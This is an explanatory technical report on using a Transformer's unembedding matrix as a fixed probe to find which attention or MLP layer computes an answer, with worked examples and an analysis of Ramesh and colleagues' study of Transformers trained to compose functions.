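# Using a Transformer's own unembedding matrix as a fixed probe to find which layer computes an answer

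## What does a Transformer hold in its middle layers?

Most current language models are Transformers, a kind of neural network. A Transformer takes text split into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To do this, it multiplies its final internal vector by a trained matrix, the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. A researcher can do the same multiplication with a vector from the middle of the network and check whether the right answer already has the highest score. Used this way, the unembedding matrix is a fixed probe, meaning that it needs no further training. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) did this after every layer of small Transformers that they had trained to apply sequences of functions. They concluded from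 these readings and from maps of the attention weights that one type of layer (attention) selects a function and another (the MLP) applies it. Whether the readings support this conclusion depends on what the middle vectors are and how they relate to the unembedding matrix.

### From token to prediction

This report covers decoder-only Transformers, in which each position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. The embedding matrix holds one vector of *d* numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The model starts from each input token's vector, usually combined with information about the token's position. In Ramesh and colleagues' main model, *d* is 120. In language models, it ranges from hundreds to tens of thousands, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

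The vector then goes through a stack of Transformer blocks, 12 of them in the main model. Each block holds two sublayers: an attention layer, followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, and also known as the feed-forward layer). If *h* is the vector at one position as it enters a block, the block makes two updates:

h′ = h + Attn(LN(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

LN stands for layer normalisation, explained below. Each sublayer computes its output from a normalised copy of the vector, then adds that output to the vector itself. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, expands the updates into one sum, so that the residual stream at any depth equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers so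 far.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. Without the learned scale and bias, (1, 3, 5, 7) becomes roughly (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares two places to put this step in the block. The original Transformer of 2017 normalises after each addition (post-LN), so the stream changes scale at every step and is no longer a plain sum. The later design (pre-LN) normalises only the copy that goes into the sublayer, as in the equations above, and adds one final normalisation before the prediction. Ramesh and colleagues' model is pre-LN, since the diagram in their appendix shows the normalisation before each sublayer, although their main text describes the blocks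 as identical to those of 2017.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head (a layer has several, working in parallel) computes from every position's vector a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights. A last matrix maps the result back to *d* numbers. The MLP layer, by contrast, has no access to other positions. It applies the same function to each position separately:

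MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

W₁ maps the vector to a larger number of hidden units (480 in Ramesh and colleagues' model, four times the vector's width). The nonlinear function σ acts on each unit, and W₂ maps the result back to the original width.

Attention heads transform information as well as move it, because each head multiplies what it moves by its own matrices. If the token vectors are linearly independent, even a fixed lookup table from tokens to tokens is a linear map, so a head with enough dimensions could in principle apply one while copying. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine which sublayer performs the lookup, and finding out requires measurement.

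After the last block, the model applies the final normalisation and then the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row of *d* numbers for each token. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This preserves their order, so the token with the highest logit is always the most probable.

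### Applying the output matrix too early

A vector from the middle of the stack has the same length *d* as the final one, so the unembedding matrix can multiply it. There is reason to expect a sensible result because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that unembedding a middle vector (a practice known in language models as the logit lens) amounts to running the model with all later updates set to zero. Elhage and colleagues stress that what a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. If the MLP layer in block 8 adds a vector that points along the unembedding row of the right token, that contribution raises the token's logit at block 8 and is normally still there at the end, up to the rescaling by the final normalisation.

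Training, however, does not directly optimize the middle vectors to be readable in this way, because the loss compares only the final prediction with the correct next token. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) made the same point about image classifiers, where the loss pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

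Applying the unembedding matrix to a middle layer can give the wrong answer even when that layer's vector already encodes the right one. Suppose a model has three-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, with unembedding rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and leave normalisation aside. An early layer encodes "the answer is A" as a large third component, so the middle vector is (0.2, 0.5, 3). The third component doesn't affect the logits, which are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so the probe predicts B. A later MLP layer responds to the third component by adding (2, 0, 0), which raises A's logit to 2.2 and leaves B's at 0.5, so the probe predicts A only after this layer.

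Real models have room to store information without changing which token has the highest logit. In Ramesh and colleagues' main set-up, the vocabulary includes 10 tokens on which the functions act and about 25 that name functions. If the vocabulary holds little else, W_U has about 35 rows for 120 dimensions, so a layer can write in at least about 85 directions without changing which token has the highest logit. (Writing in these directions alters the overall scale at the final normalisation, but that normalisation has no bias terms, so all logits shrink or grow together.) This counting argument fails for large language models, which have more tokens than dimensions. Even so, Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings and unembeddings in large models were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the residual stream free for other uses.

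Belrose and colleagues identify two other kinds of problem. Later layers may add something other than zero on average, and the model can come to rely on that constant. Cutting off those layers removes it, which skews the reading in the same way for every input. The directions that represent a feature may also change from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, an open language model, the statistics of the middle vectors differed more between layers that were further apart, and the final layer often differed sharply from those before it. A wrong early reading is therefore weak evidence that the answer is missing, but correct readings over many inputs are much stronger evidence that it is present.

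### When input and output share a matrix

Many models use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, which is called weight tying. Press and Wolf, in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), recommended it after finding that it improved the predictions of the language models of the time. It also saves parameters. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), calculate that the two matrices make up over 73% of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million, and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Whether a model uses weight tying now depends mostly on its size. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that do, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among those that don't. Ramesh and colleagues use weight tying in their models.

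Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices affects what the fixed probe returns before any layer has acted. At that point, leaving out position and normalisation, the logit of token *j* is the dot product of its vector with that of the input token. If the vectors have similar lengths and point in different directions, the input token itself gets the highest logit, and the layers have to add enough to the residual stream for another token to overtake it. Untied models don't have this constraint. Elhage and colleagues note that the direct path from embedding to unembedding in these models is best used for simple statistics of which token follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", and that the unembedding shouldn't be expected to invert the embedding despite its name. A tied matrix can't store such pairs on the direct path because its dot products are symmetric, so "Obama" after "Barack"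 would get the same score as "Barack" after "Obama".

Using the same matrix for input and output (tying) does not seem to make a model's early layers easier to read, and may make them harder. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied training run of the model OLMo-1B. After the best linear alignment, the tied matrix had a mean cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.719 with the untied output matrix but only 0.525 with the untied input matrix. Their explanation is that the learning signal from the output end dominates early in training, so the shared matrix becomes mainly an output matrix. They then fitted a linear correction for each layer to bring its readings as close as possible to the final prediction. At the input layer, the tied model's reading was still about 9.2 bits away, compared with 7.0 for the untied model. The two runs used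 different versions of the training data, which makes the comparison somewhat less certain.

### Linear probes, and three questions about an answer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vector as its input. Alain and Bengio introduced it in this form:

prediction = softmax(Wh + b)

where *h* is the vector at some layer, and W and b are the probe's own weights. The researcher fits these to predict a chosen label and leaves the model as it is. Alain and Bengio liken the probes to thermometers placed at many points of the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last, almost without a reversal on the way. The label need not be the one that the model itself predicts: in the general scheme of Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, the model might judge the sentiment of a text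 while the probe looks for parts of speech. The fixed probe has the same linear form, with W_U in place of W and nothing left to fit, and Ramesh and colleagues do call their measurement a linear probe.

When a probe scores well at a layer, people may say that the model "knows" the answer there. They could mean that the vector contains the answer, that it contains the answer in the form the output uses, or that the model uses the answer.

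In the strict sense of information theory, it takes little for a layer to contain information about the answer. Alain and Bengio recall the data processing inequality, by which no step of a calculation can add information about the label that its input lacked. In a Transformer, the MLP layer computes h″ only from h′ at the same position, so it can't add information about the answer to that position. Only attention can, by bringing it in from other positions. This holds even when the MLP layer supplies a fact from its weights, because the word "France" already determines the capital, given a table of countries and capitals. So when a reading improves after an MLP layer, the layer has changed the form of the information without adding any.

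The form of the information matters, however. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with a dump of the file's bytes. The dump holds more information, but nobody could act on it in time. Most of what a network does is convert information it already has into a form that a simple readout can use, and in a case like Ramesh and colleagues', that conversion may be exactly what we would call computing the function. A probe with trained weights can find an answer in any linear form, but the fixed probe detects it only in the form that the model's own output stage reads, so it would have missed the third number in the example with A and B.

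Neither probe shows that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov lists this among the main limitations of probing, and Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026), a study of how much information survives at each stage of a model, cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from the internal vectors of models that went on to output a false one. Showing that a model uses the information requires an intervention. Amnesic probing removes the vector's component along the direction that the probe relies on and tests whether the model performs worse. Activation patching replaces all or part of a vector with its counterpart from a run on another input and records how the output changes. But Barez and colleagues caution that an unchanged output after a removal doesn't prove that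 the model ignored the information, because a second copy may have reached the output by another path.

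## How is accuracy measured after each attention and MLP layer?

Ramesh and colleagues describe how they took their readings in a short passage of their appendix. Written out step by step, the procedure is:

1. Choose a set of prompts, and for each one a position where the model should predict a known next token.
2. Run the model on each prompt. In every block, store the vector at that position twice: once after the attention layer has added its output (h′ in the equations above) and once after the MLP layer has added its own (h″).
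3. Multiply each stored vector by the unembedding matrix, with or without the final normalisation, to get one logit per token.
4. Take the token with the highest logit as the prediction. Score it 1 if it is the correct token and 0 if not.
5. Average the scores over all prompts, separately for each sublayer.

A model with N blocks gives 2N accuracies, so Ramesh and colleagues' 12-block main model gives 24. They averaged each accuracy over 1,000 inputs and 200 compositions of functions. They also applied a softmax to the logits, which doesn't change the accuracy.

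To credit each sublayer with its part in the rise, number the sublayers from 1 to 2N and write Aₖ for the accuracy after sublayer k. The gain of that sublayer is

gₖ = Aₖ − Aₖ₋₁

To calculate the first attention layer's gain, the researcher also measures the accuracy A₀ from the input vector before any sublayer has acted. Suppose A₀ is 10% in a two-block model, and accuracy after each of the four sublayers is 10%, 30%, 28% and 95%. The attention layers then have gains of 0 and −2 points, and the MLP layers have gains of 20 and 67. The gains always add up to the total rise, here 85 points. Each gain is a net figure, so a gain of zero can mean that a sublayer corrected some predictions and made equally many others wrong.

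The last accuracy, A₂N, can be used to check the code. When the probe includes the final normalisation, it does the same calculation after the last MLP layer as the model does to produce its output, so A₂N must equal the model's ordinary accuracy on the same prompts.

### Which vector to read

A Transformer predicts the next token from the vector at the current position, so the researcher reads the vector one position before the answer. In Ramesh and colleagues' step-by-step format, a sequence opens with five task tokens, which name the functions, and six data tokens, each chosen at random from ten possible tokens. The six results of the first function come next, then the six results of applying the second function to those, and so on, for 30 result tokens in all. The functions in the probing experiment are bijections, lookup tables that send each of the ten possible data tokens to a different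 output, and they act on each of the six tokens separately.

Because the results come in groups of six, the next result is the lookup of the token five places before the reading position. The residual stream at the reading position starts from a different token, the one the model has just written, so attention has to bring in both the task token and the right data token. Before any layer has acted, a tied unembedding matrix tends to return the current token. That would be right about one time in ten, the natural baseline for A₀, because the data tokens are independent and each of the ten is equally likely.

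The researcher also has to choose whether the input before the reading position contains the correct earlier results or the model's own. Ramesh and colleagues measured the model's ordinary accuracy both ways, calling the first guided generation and the second free generation. The trends were mostly the same, but models trained only on compositions of two functions did well in guided generation and not in free generation. Guided input is more convenient for the probe because one pass over a complete, correct sequence gives a reading at every result position, and an early mistake can't affect later readings.

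Every reading in Ramesh and colleagues' procedure includes the residual stream. A researcher can instead unembed a sublayer's output alone, before the addition. This shows which tokens the sublayer promotes, but it can't replace Aₖ, because a sublayer may strongly promote the right token and that token may still rank below another after the addition. Nina (2023), in *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, took both kinds of reading from Llama-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. On the prompt "Pineapples are a delicious fruit", the output of the attention layer in block 24 pointed to Hawaii when read alone, yet the model went on to write about eating the fruit fresh or using it in cooking.

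The library TransformerLens, which stores a model's internal vectors for inspection, has a function that collects the running residual stream. By default, the function returns only the vectors at the boundaries between blocks, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*. A researcher can then measure the gain in accuracy from each block, but can't divide it between attention and MLP. A separate option adds the vectors between attention and MLP within each block.

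### Whether to apply the final normalisation

Ramesh and colleagues write that they pass each stored vector through the final embedding layer and a softmax. They don't mention a layer normalisation before that layer, but their architecture is nanoGPT, a small open-source implementation of GPT-style Transformers, and the copy of its code on Hugging Face defines a normalisation for the end of the network. It is therefore unclear whether their probe included this step. Nina applied it to everything she decoded, and TransformerLens recommends it.

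Whether the omission could alter the accuracies depends on what the normalisation does to the order of the tokens. Write hᵢ for the entries of the stored vector, m for their mean and s for their standard deviation. Let wⱼᵢ be the entries of token j's row in the unembedding matrix, and γᵢ the learned scale for dimension i. With the normalisation, and leaving out any bias, the logit of token j is

logitⱼ = (1/s) Σᵢ wⱼᵢ γᵢ (hᵢ − m)

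Dividing by s can't change the top token, because s is positive and the same for every token. A researcher who needs only accuracy can skip this part of the normalisation.

Subtracting the mean can change the top token. Suppose tokens A and B have unembedding rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the stored vector h is (2, 2, 3), and the learned scales are all 1. The raw logits are 4 for A and 3 for B, so A is the top token. Subtracting the mean of h, 7/3, leaves (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), and the logits become −2/3 for A and 2/3 for B. A's logit falls twice as much as B's because A's row sums to 2 and B's to 1. If all rows had the same sum after multiplication by the learned scales, every logit would change by the same amount and the order would stay the same.

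Unequal learned scales can also reverse the order. Let the rows be A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0), and let h = (3, 2, −5), whose mean is already zero. The raw logits are 3 and 2, which favour A. Learned scales of (0.5, 1, 1) change them to 1.5 and 2 before the division by s, which favours B. Mintlify's *Transformer blocks*, a guide to nanoGPT's code, shows that each dimension has its own scale, which starts at 1 and changes during training. The bias is optional, and Ramesh and colleagues' model has none. Where a model has one, it adds a fixed amount to each token's logit and so can favour some tokens on every input.

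Both effects can be folded into the unembedding matrix. Multiplying each row by the learned scales and then subtracting the row's own mean gives a new fixed matrix that produces exactly the same token ranking as the normalised reading. A probe without the normalisation is therefore still a fixed linear probe, but it tests for the answer in a slightly different form from the one the model's output stage uses, so its accuracy could be lower or higher at any given layer. Running both versions would show how much the choice matters, and this takes almost no extra compute once the vectors are stored.

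### Which tokens compete

The top token depends on which tokens are considered. Ramesh and colleagues describe predictions over the next token and mention no restriction, which suggests that they considered the whole vocabulary, both the ten data tokens and the task tokens. A researcher could instead compare only the ten data tokens, since the answer is always one of them. Random guessing would then be correct 10% of the time, compared with about 3% for the full vocabulary of roughly 35 tokens.

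Restricting the candidate tokens can't lower the accuracy at any reading as long as the correct token is included, because a token with the highest logit in the whole vocabulary also has the highest logit in any subset that contains it. But the restriction can change which sublayer a gain in accuracy is attributed to. Suppose the right answer is b, and after an attention layer the logits are 2.0 for a task token, 1.2 for b and 0.9 for a. The MLP layer then lowers the task token to 0.1, while b ends at 1.3 and a at 0.8. Over the whole vocabulary, the reading changes from wrong to right at the MLP layer, so the whole gain is attributed to that layer. If only the data tokens are candidates, none of it is, because b already had the highest logit before the MLP layer.

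This possibility affects the claim that MLP layers apply the functions. If attention copies a task token into the stream nearly unchanged, and the model uses the same matrix for input and output, the copy raises the task token's own logit. Part of the rise in accuracy after the MLP layer might then come from lowering that logit. A second accuracy curve, with only data tokens as candidates, would distinguish this effect from the MLP layer ranking the answer above the other possible answers.

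In language models, the set of possible answers is rarely so clear. A common solution is to pick one wrong token and track the difference between its logit and the correct token's. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to", the correct token is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". The difference shows which name has the higher logit, but ignores any third token that may have a higher logit than both. TransformerLens provides this calculation with a warning that choosing the tokens is important and difficult.

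### Accuracy, margin or probability

Accuracy measures only whether the correct token has the highest logit. The logit margin, the correct token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, also measures how far its logit is above or below that of its closest rival. The table shows four successive readings for a single input. Its last column gives the probability of the correct token in the simplest case, where only one other token has non-negligible probability.

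| Reading | Logit margin | Accuracy | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 4 | +0.3 | 1 | 0.57 |

The margin rises by 3.3 in total, and the step from reading 3 to reading 4 contributes 0.5 of that, or about 15%. Measured by accuracy, that step accounts for the entire gain. The largest gain in margin is 1.5, between readings 1 and 2, and the largest gain in probability is 0.27, between readings 2 and 3. The most important sublayer is therefore different under each score, even though all three scores are computed from the same vectors. Accuracy jumps when the correct token becomes the top prediction, but earlier sublayers may have closed most of the gap.

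Averaging over many inputs makes the jump in accuracy more gradual but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the three steps add 1.5, 1.3 and 0.5 to every input's margin, and the starting margins are spread evenly between −4 and −2. After the first step, all margins are still negative, so accuracy remains 0. After the second, they lie between −1.2 and 0.8, so accuracy is 40%, and after the third it is 65%. The largest gain now comes at the second step instead of the third, as it did for the single input, even though only the starting margins have changed and the sublayers add the same amounts as before.

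When an answer has several tokens, researchers can measure accuracy per token or per complete answer. Ramesh and colleagues report the model's ordinary accuracy as an average over single tokens. Requiring all six tokens of a result to be right would make a rise in accuracy look sharper and later. If errors were independent, per-token accuracies of 50%, 90% and 99% would correspond to 2%, 53% and 94% for the complete answer. When Ramesh and colleagues compared such measures for the model's ordinary accuracy, the overall trends stayed the same.

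Accuracy is uninformative when the model itself doesn't rank the expected answer first. TransformerLens illustrates this with a very small language model, tiny-stories-1M, and the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". Among 50,257 tokens, counting from zero, " road" ranks 4,442 at the start, 78 at the start of the seventh block, 387 one block later, and 6 after the last block. Accuracy is 0 at all nine readings. The rank shows both the progress and the setback, though a step from 4,442 to 382 is hard to compare with one from 387 to 6.

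The margin also has weaknesses. It rises when the correct token's logit goes up, but also when the leading rival's goes down, as in the example with the task token. Unlike accuracy, it also depends on the normalisation. If a sublayer writes a large vector in directions that leave the logits before division unchanged, s grows, and a fresh normalisation shrinks every margin. TransformerLens avoids this by dividing all the stored vectors by the scale factor from the model's actual final normalisation, which puts the steps on a common scale. For the difference between two chosen tokens, the steps are then exactly the sublayers' contributions, because after the division each contribution is a plain sum over the dimensions. For the margin, this holds only while the strongest rival stays the same.

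Accuracy is easy to interpret and is a reasonable way to find where an answer becomes readable. Estimating how much each sublayer contributed also requires the logit difference.

### A one-layer Transformer that can be checked by hand

Ramesh and colleagues also built a single-block Transformer whose weights they chose by hand, and proved that it applies any sequence of functions correctly when it writes out the intermediate results. They used it as a hypothesis about what trained models might do. It is useful here because every reading can be worked out exactly.

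The construction is simpler than a real Transformer. It has no layer normalisation, and its attention layer uses the match scores directly, without a softmax. Each token has its own coordinate, which is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. Separate coordinates hold position information, and the unembedding matrix gives them zero weight. A token's logit is therefore the number in its coordinate.

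A small example of the mechanism uses three data tokens, a, b and c, and two functions, F₁ and F₂. F₁ sends a to b, b to c and c to a. F₂ swaps a and b and leaves c unchanged. In the coordinates (a, b, c, F₁, F₂), the data token a is the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the task token F₁ is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The prompt is F₁ followed by a, so the correct next token is b.

At the start, the stream at the second position is a. The fixed probe gives a logit of 1 to a and 0 to every other token, so it incorrectly predicts a.

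The attention layer then brings in the task token. Each data token has the same position code as the task token that applies to it, and different codes are at right angles to one another, so the match score is 1 for the relevant task token and 0 for the others. What attention moves passes through a matrix that keeps only the task-token coordinates. (The position also matches itself, but a data token has nothing in those coordinates to contribute.) The stream becomes

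a + F₁ = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0)

Now a and F₁ tie with a logit of 1 each and b still has 0, so the prediction is wrong no matter how the software breaks the tie. In the full construction, which has three functions, the model writes its result and runs again, and the position code of the new token matches the next task token.

The MLP layer has one hidden unit for every pair of a data token and a function, which makes six. The input to a unit is the coordinate of its data token minus the coordinates of all the functions other than its own. With a + F₁ in the stream, the inputs are:

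| Hidden unit | Input | After the nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| a with F₁ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| b with F₁ | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| c with F₁ | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| a with F₂ | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| b with F₂ | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| c with F₂ | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

The nonlinearity is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A unit ends up active only if both its data token and its function are present, so it works as a logical AND. The matrix W₂ holds a vector for each unit, and the layer adds that vector to the stream when the unit is active, much like an entry in a lookup table. For the unit that detects a with F₁, the vector is b − a − F₁, which gives

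(a + F₁) + (b − a − F₁) = b

If the MLP unit added b without subtracting a and F₁, the stream would be a + b + F₁, with three tokens tied at 1, and the prediction would depend on how the software breaks ties. Adding 2b instead would break the tie but leave a and F₁ in the stream. Subtracting them gives exactly the vector for b, with a margin of 1 over everything else.

The same calculation for all six combinations gives the following top tokens.

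| Input | Correct answer | Before attention | After attention | After the MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a under F₁ | b | a | a or F₁ (tie) | b |
| b under F₁ | c | b | b or F₁ (tie) | c |
| c under F₁ | a | c | c or F₁ (tie) | a |
| a under F₂ | b | a | a or F₂ (tie) | b |
| b under F₂ | a | b | b or F₂ (tie) | a |
| c under F₂ | c | c | c or F₂ (tie) | c |

Before attention, the probe is right in one case out of six, and only because F₂ leaves c unchanged. After attention, it is right in at most one case, depending on how the tie is broken. After the MLP layer, it is right in all six. The average margin goes from −0.67 to −0.83 and then to 1, so in this model both accuracy and margin improve only at the MLP layer.

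In this example, subtracting the mean would change nothing, because every row of the unembedding matrix has the same sum. Unequal learned scales would break the ties in favour of either the data token or the task token. If the candidates were limited to a, b and c, there would be no ties, and the accuracy measured after attention would be exactly 1/6.

The model depends on the attention layer even though that layer's gain is zero or less. If we remove it and leave the MLP layer unchanged, the stream has no task token to suppress the units for the wrong function, so both units for the current data token become active. For a, both add b, which is right under either function. For c, the result is a, which is right only under F₁. For b, the tokens a and c tie, and either choice is right under only one function. The model now gets four of the six cases right, the most any method could get without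 knowing the function. By this test, attention is responsible for two of the six correct answers. Its gain on the fixed probe doesn't reflect them because they become visible only after the MLP layer has used the task token that attention added.

In general, the construction needs one hidden unit for each pair of a function and a data token. Ramesh and colleagues put this at 210 for their experiments, which used 21 functions and ten data tokens. Their trained one-layer models needed about 500, and they conjecture that the extra units make training easier.

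They also built a deeper version, with one block per function, for prompts where the model has to give the final result directly, without writing the intermediate ones. Each attention layer adds the next task token to the stream, and each MLP layer replaces the current data token with the looked-up value. This version must also remove the old task token, because a leftover F₁ would reduce the input to exactly the units in the next block that should respond to F₂.

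For a task with several steps, the accuracy curve also depends on which token counts as correct at each depth. For example, applying F₁, then F₂, then F₁ again to the token b gives c, c and a. If we ignore the task tokens that tie with the data token after each attention layer, the fixed probe finds b at the start, c after the first and second MLP layers, and a after the third. Comparing every reading with the final answer, a, credits the third MLP layer with the entire gain in accuracy, although each of the three layers carried out one lookup. The probe is right after every MLP layer if the researcher instead compares each reading with the intermediate result due at that point.

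## What did the measurement find in Transformers trained to compose functions?

Ramesh and colleagues trained their main model on about 3% of the function sequences it would later have to apply. The fixed probe's accuracy rose sharply after the MLP layers in the last few blocks and rarely rose after an attention layer. They conclude that attention selects a function and the MLP applies it. This is well supported for a one-layer model, partly by an argument they don't make themselves, but the evidence is weaker for the deeper models.

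### The functions and the training data

The prompt has five slots for task tokens. Each slot has its own set of five functions, made up of four bijections and the identity, which leaves every token unchanged. All slots share the identity, so there are 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 different functions. Choosing one function for each slot from that slot's set gives 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, which Ramesh and colleagues call in-order compositions. If any of the 21 functions could go in any slot, there would be 21⁵, or about 4.1 million, sequences.

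The probed model was trained on 100,000 sequences generated from 100 of the 3,125 compositions, chosen at random. Its accuracy over all 3,125 was 100% to the nearest percent. Training on 50 compositions gave 98%, and training on 25 gave 75%. A model trained on only one function at a time, with the identity in the other four slots, reached 14%. Adding ten random compositions to its training data raised this to 93%.

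The probed model was not trained on 97% of the compositions it could carry out, so it must have been reusing the individual functions. If it had only memorised whole compositions, it would have failed on the new ones, and probing it would show little about how it applies a single function.

The probed model used the step-by-step format, in which each forward pass (one run through the layers) needs only one lookup. In what Ramesh and colleagues call the direct format, the six final results come immediately after the six data tokens, so one pass has to compute the combined result of all five functions.

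### Where the accuracy rose

In Ramesh and colleagues' 12-layer model, the sharp increases in the probe's accuracy came after MLP layers near the end of the stack. They published the accuracies as curves, without a table of values, so the shape of the rise is clearer than its exact size.

They repeated the measurement on 15 models with between 1 and 60 layers. In the one-layer model, accuracy didn't increase after attention but jumped after the MLP layer, so they concluded that the MLP computes the function entirely. In most of the models, accuracy rose in the second half of the stack, and it rose more gradually in models with more layers.

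One sentence in the paper, in the caption of the figure with all 15 models, contradicts this account. In both the preprint and the ICML version, Ramesh and colleagues wrote there that the sharp increase in accuracy comes after an attention layer. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the main text cites the same figure as evidence that accuracy rarely increases after attention, and the appendix text accompanying the figure places the increase after the MLP layers.

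The gradual rise in deeper models has at least two explanations. Different functions might become readable in different blocks. Each function's curve would then have a sharp step, and averaging over 200 compositions would smooth the steps into a slope. Alternatively, many MLP layers might each add a little to the correct token's logit for every function. Ramesh and colleagues favour the view that the functions are spread over the layers, but the averaged curve is consistent with both explanations. Plotting a separate curve for each of the 21 functions would help distinguish them and would need no new runs of the model.

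In a separate experiment with 50 training compositions, accuracy fell in very deep models. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training, so the curves for the deepest models may partly reflect imperfect learning.

### What copying alone would score

Some of the rise in accuracy could occur without the model applying any function. To produce the next result, the model has to bring the right data token to the reading position. If the fixed probe returned that data token unchanged, it would sometimes be right. Ramesh and colleagues don't give a figure for this, but it follows from their set-up. In a random in-order composition, the function in a given slot is the identity one time in five, and then the copy is always correct. In the other four cases the function is a bijection, and a random bijection on ten tokens leaves a given token unchanged one time in ten. The expected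 accuracy of pure copying is therefore

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

The exact value depends on which 20 bijections Ramesh and colleagues drew, but it would usually be within a few points of 28%. Copying could add about 18 points to the 10% baseline, so only accuracy well above 28% is evidence that the model has applied the functions.

In the one-layer model, accuracy stays flat after attention. That model solves the task, so its attention layer must bring in the data token. If the copied token had become the top token there, accuracy would have risen to about 28%. The copy must therefore either lie in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't read or have a lower logit than some other token, such as the current token or the task token. In either case, part of the jump after the MLP layer could come from making the copy the top token. The rest of the jump, from 28% to the model's full accuracy,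 can't be explained that way.

### What the attention maps add

The second line of evidence comes from the attention weights of a one-layer model. Ramesh and colleagues trained it on 50 random in-order compositions in the step-by-step format, fixed the task tokens, and averaged the weights over 1,000 sets of data tokens. At each step, nearly all the attention went to the task token for that step and the data token its function applied to. The pattern looked the same for other choices of task tokens.

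A one-layer model must attend to the task tokens to solve the task, but the attention maps also show that it attends to the relevant one of the five. If it had attended equally to all five, the MLP layer would have had to work out which function to apply.

The maps also show that selection is fairly simple here. At the third step, the relevant task token is always in the third slot and the relevant data token is always five places before the reading position. An attention head could find both by position alone, as the one in the hand-built model does.

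If attention weights depend only on position, there is a strong reason why the MLP has to apply the functions in a one-layer model. With fixed weights, the attention layer adds one vector that depends only on the data token and another that depends only on the task token, so every logit after attention is a sum of separate contributions from the two tokens.

To see why a sum isn't enough, take two data tokens, a and b, and two functions, the identity and a function that swaps a and b. Let D(x) be the amount by which data token x favours the answer a over the answer b, and let T(F) be the same quantity for the task token of F. (The current token also contributes, but if it is the same in all cases, its contribution can be included in T.) The readout prefers a when D + T is positive and b when it is negative. To get all four cases right, it needs:

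| Function | Data token | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | a | a | D(a) + T(identity) > 0 |
| Identity | b | b | D(b) + T(identity) < 0 |
| Swap | a | b | D(a) + T(swap) < 0 |
| Swap | b | a | D(b) + T(swap) > 0 |

The conditions for the identity require D(a) to be larger than D(b), and those for the swap require the opposite, so no choice of numbers satisfies both. Summing the corresponding conditions over all ten tokens gives the same contradiction for any two different bijections, because each bijection uses every possible answer exactly once and the task token's contributions cancel.

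So after attention alone, no linear readout, fixed or trained, can be right on every input for even two different bijections. The model needs a step in which the effect of the data token depends on the task token, and in a one-layer model with fixed attention weights, only the MLP layer can provide it. (The final normalisation doesn't help, since the normalised reading ranks the tokens as a fixed linear readout would.)

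The argument's one weak point is that Ramesh and colleagues' attention maps are averages over 1,000 inputs, which could hide weights that vary with the data token. If the weights vary, attention can combine the two tokens nonlinearly, and the contradiction no longer follows.

In the 12-layer model, the argument covers only the first attention layer. By the second block, an MLP layer has acted at every position, so later attention layers can move vectors that contain partly computed results. If an early block looked up the answer and a late MLP layer only made it readable, the fixed probe would show the same late jump as if the late layer had done the lookup.

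Ramesh and colleagues don't present attention maps for the deeper models because they found it hard to see a pattern in the 12-layer model. They hypothesize that attention heads in each block of these models detect whether the prompt names a function that the block's MLP layer implements and, if so, pass the data through that layer.

### Functions outside their usual slots

The hand-built one-layer model applies any function in any slot. A trained model would do the same if attention simply delivered the task token for the current step and the MLP layer looked up the result. Ramesh and colleagues' tests on out-of-order compositions show that models trained only on in-order compositions don't work this way.

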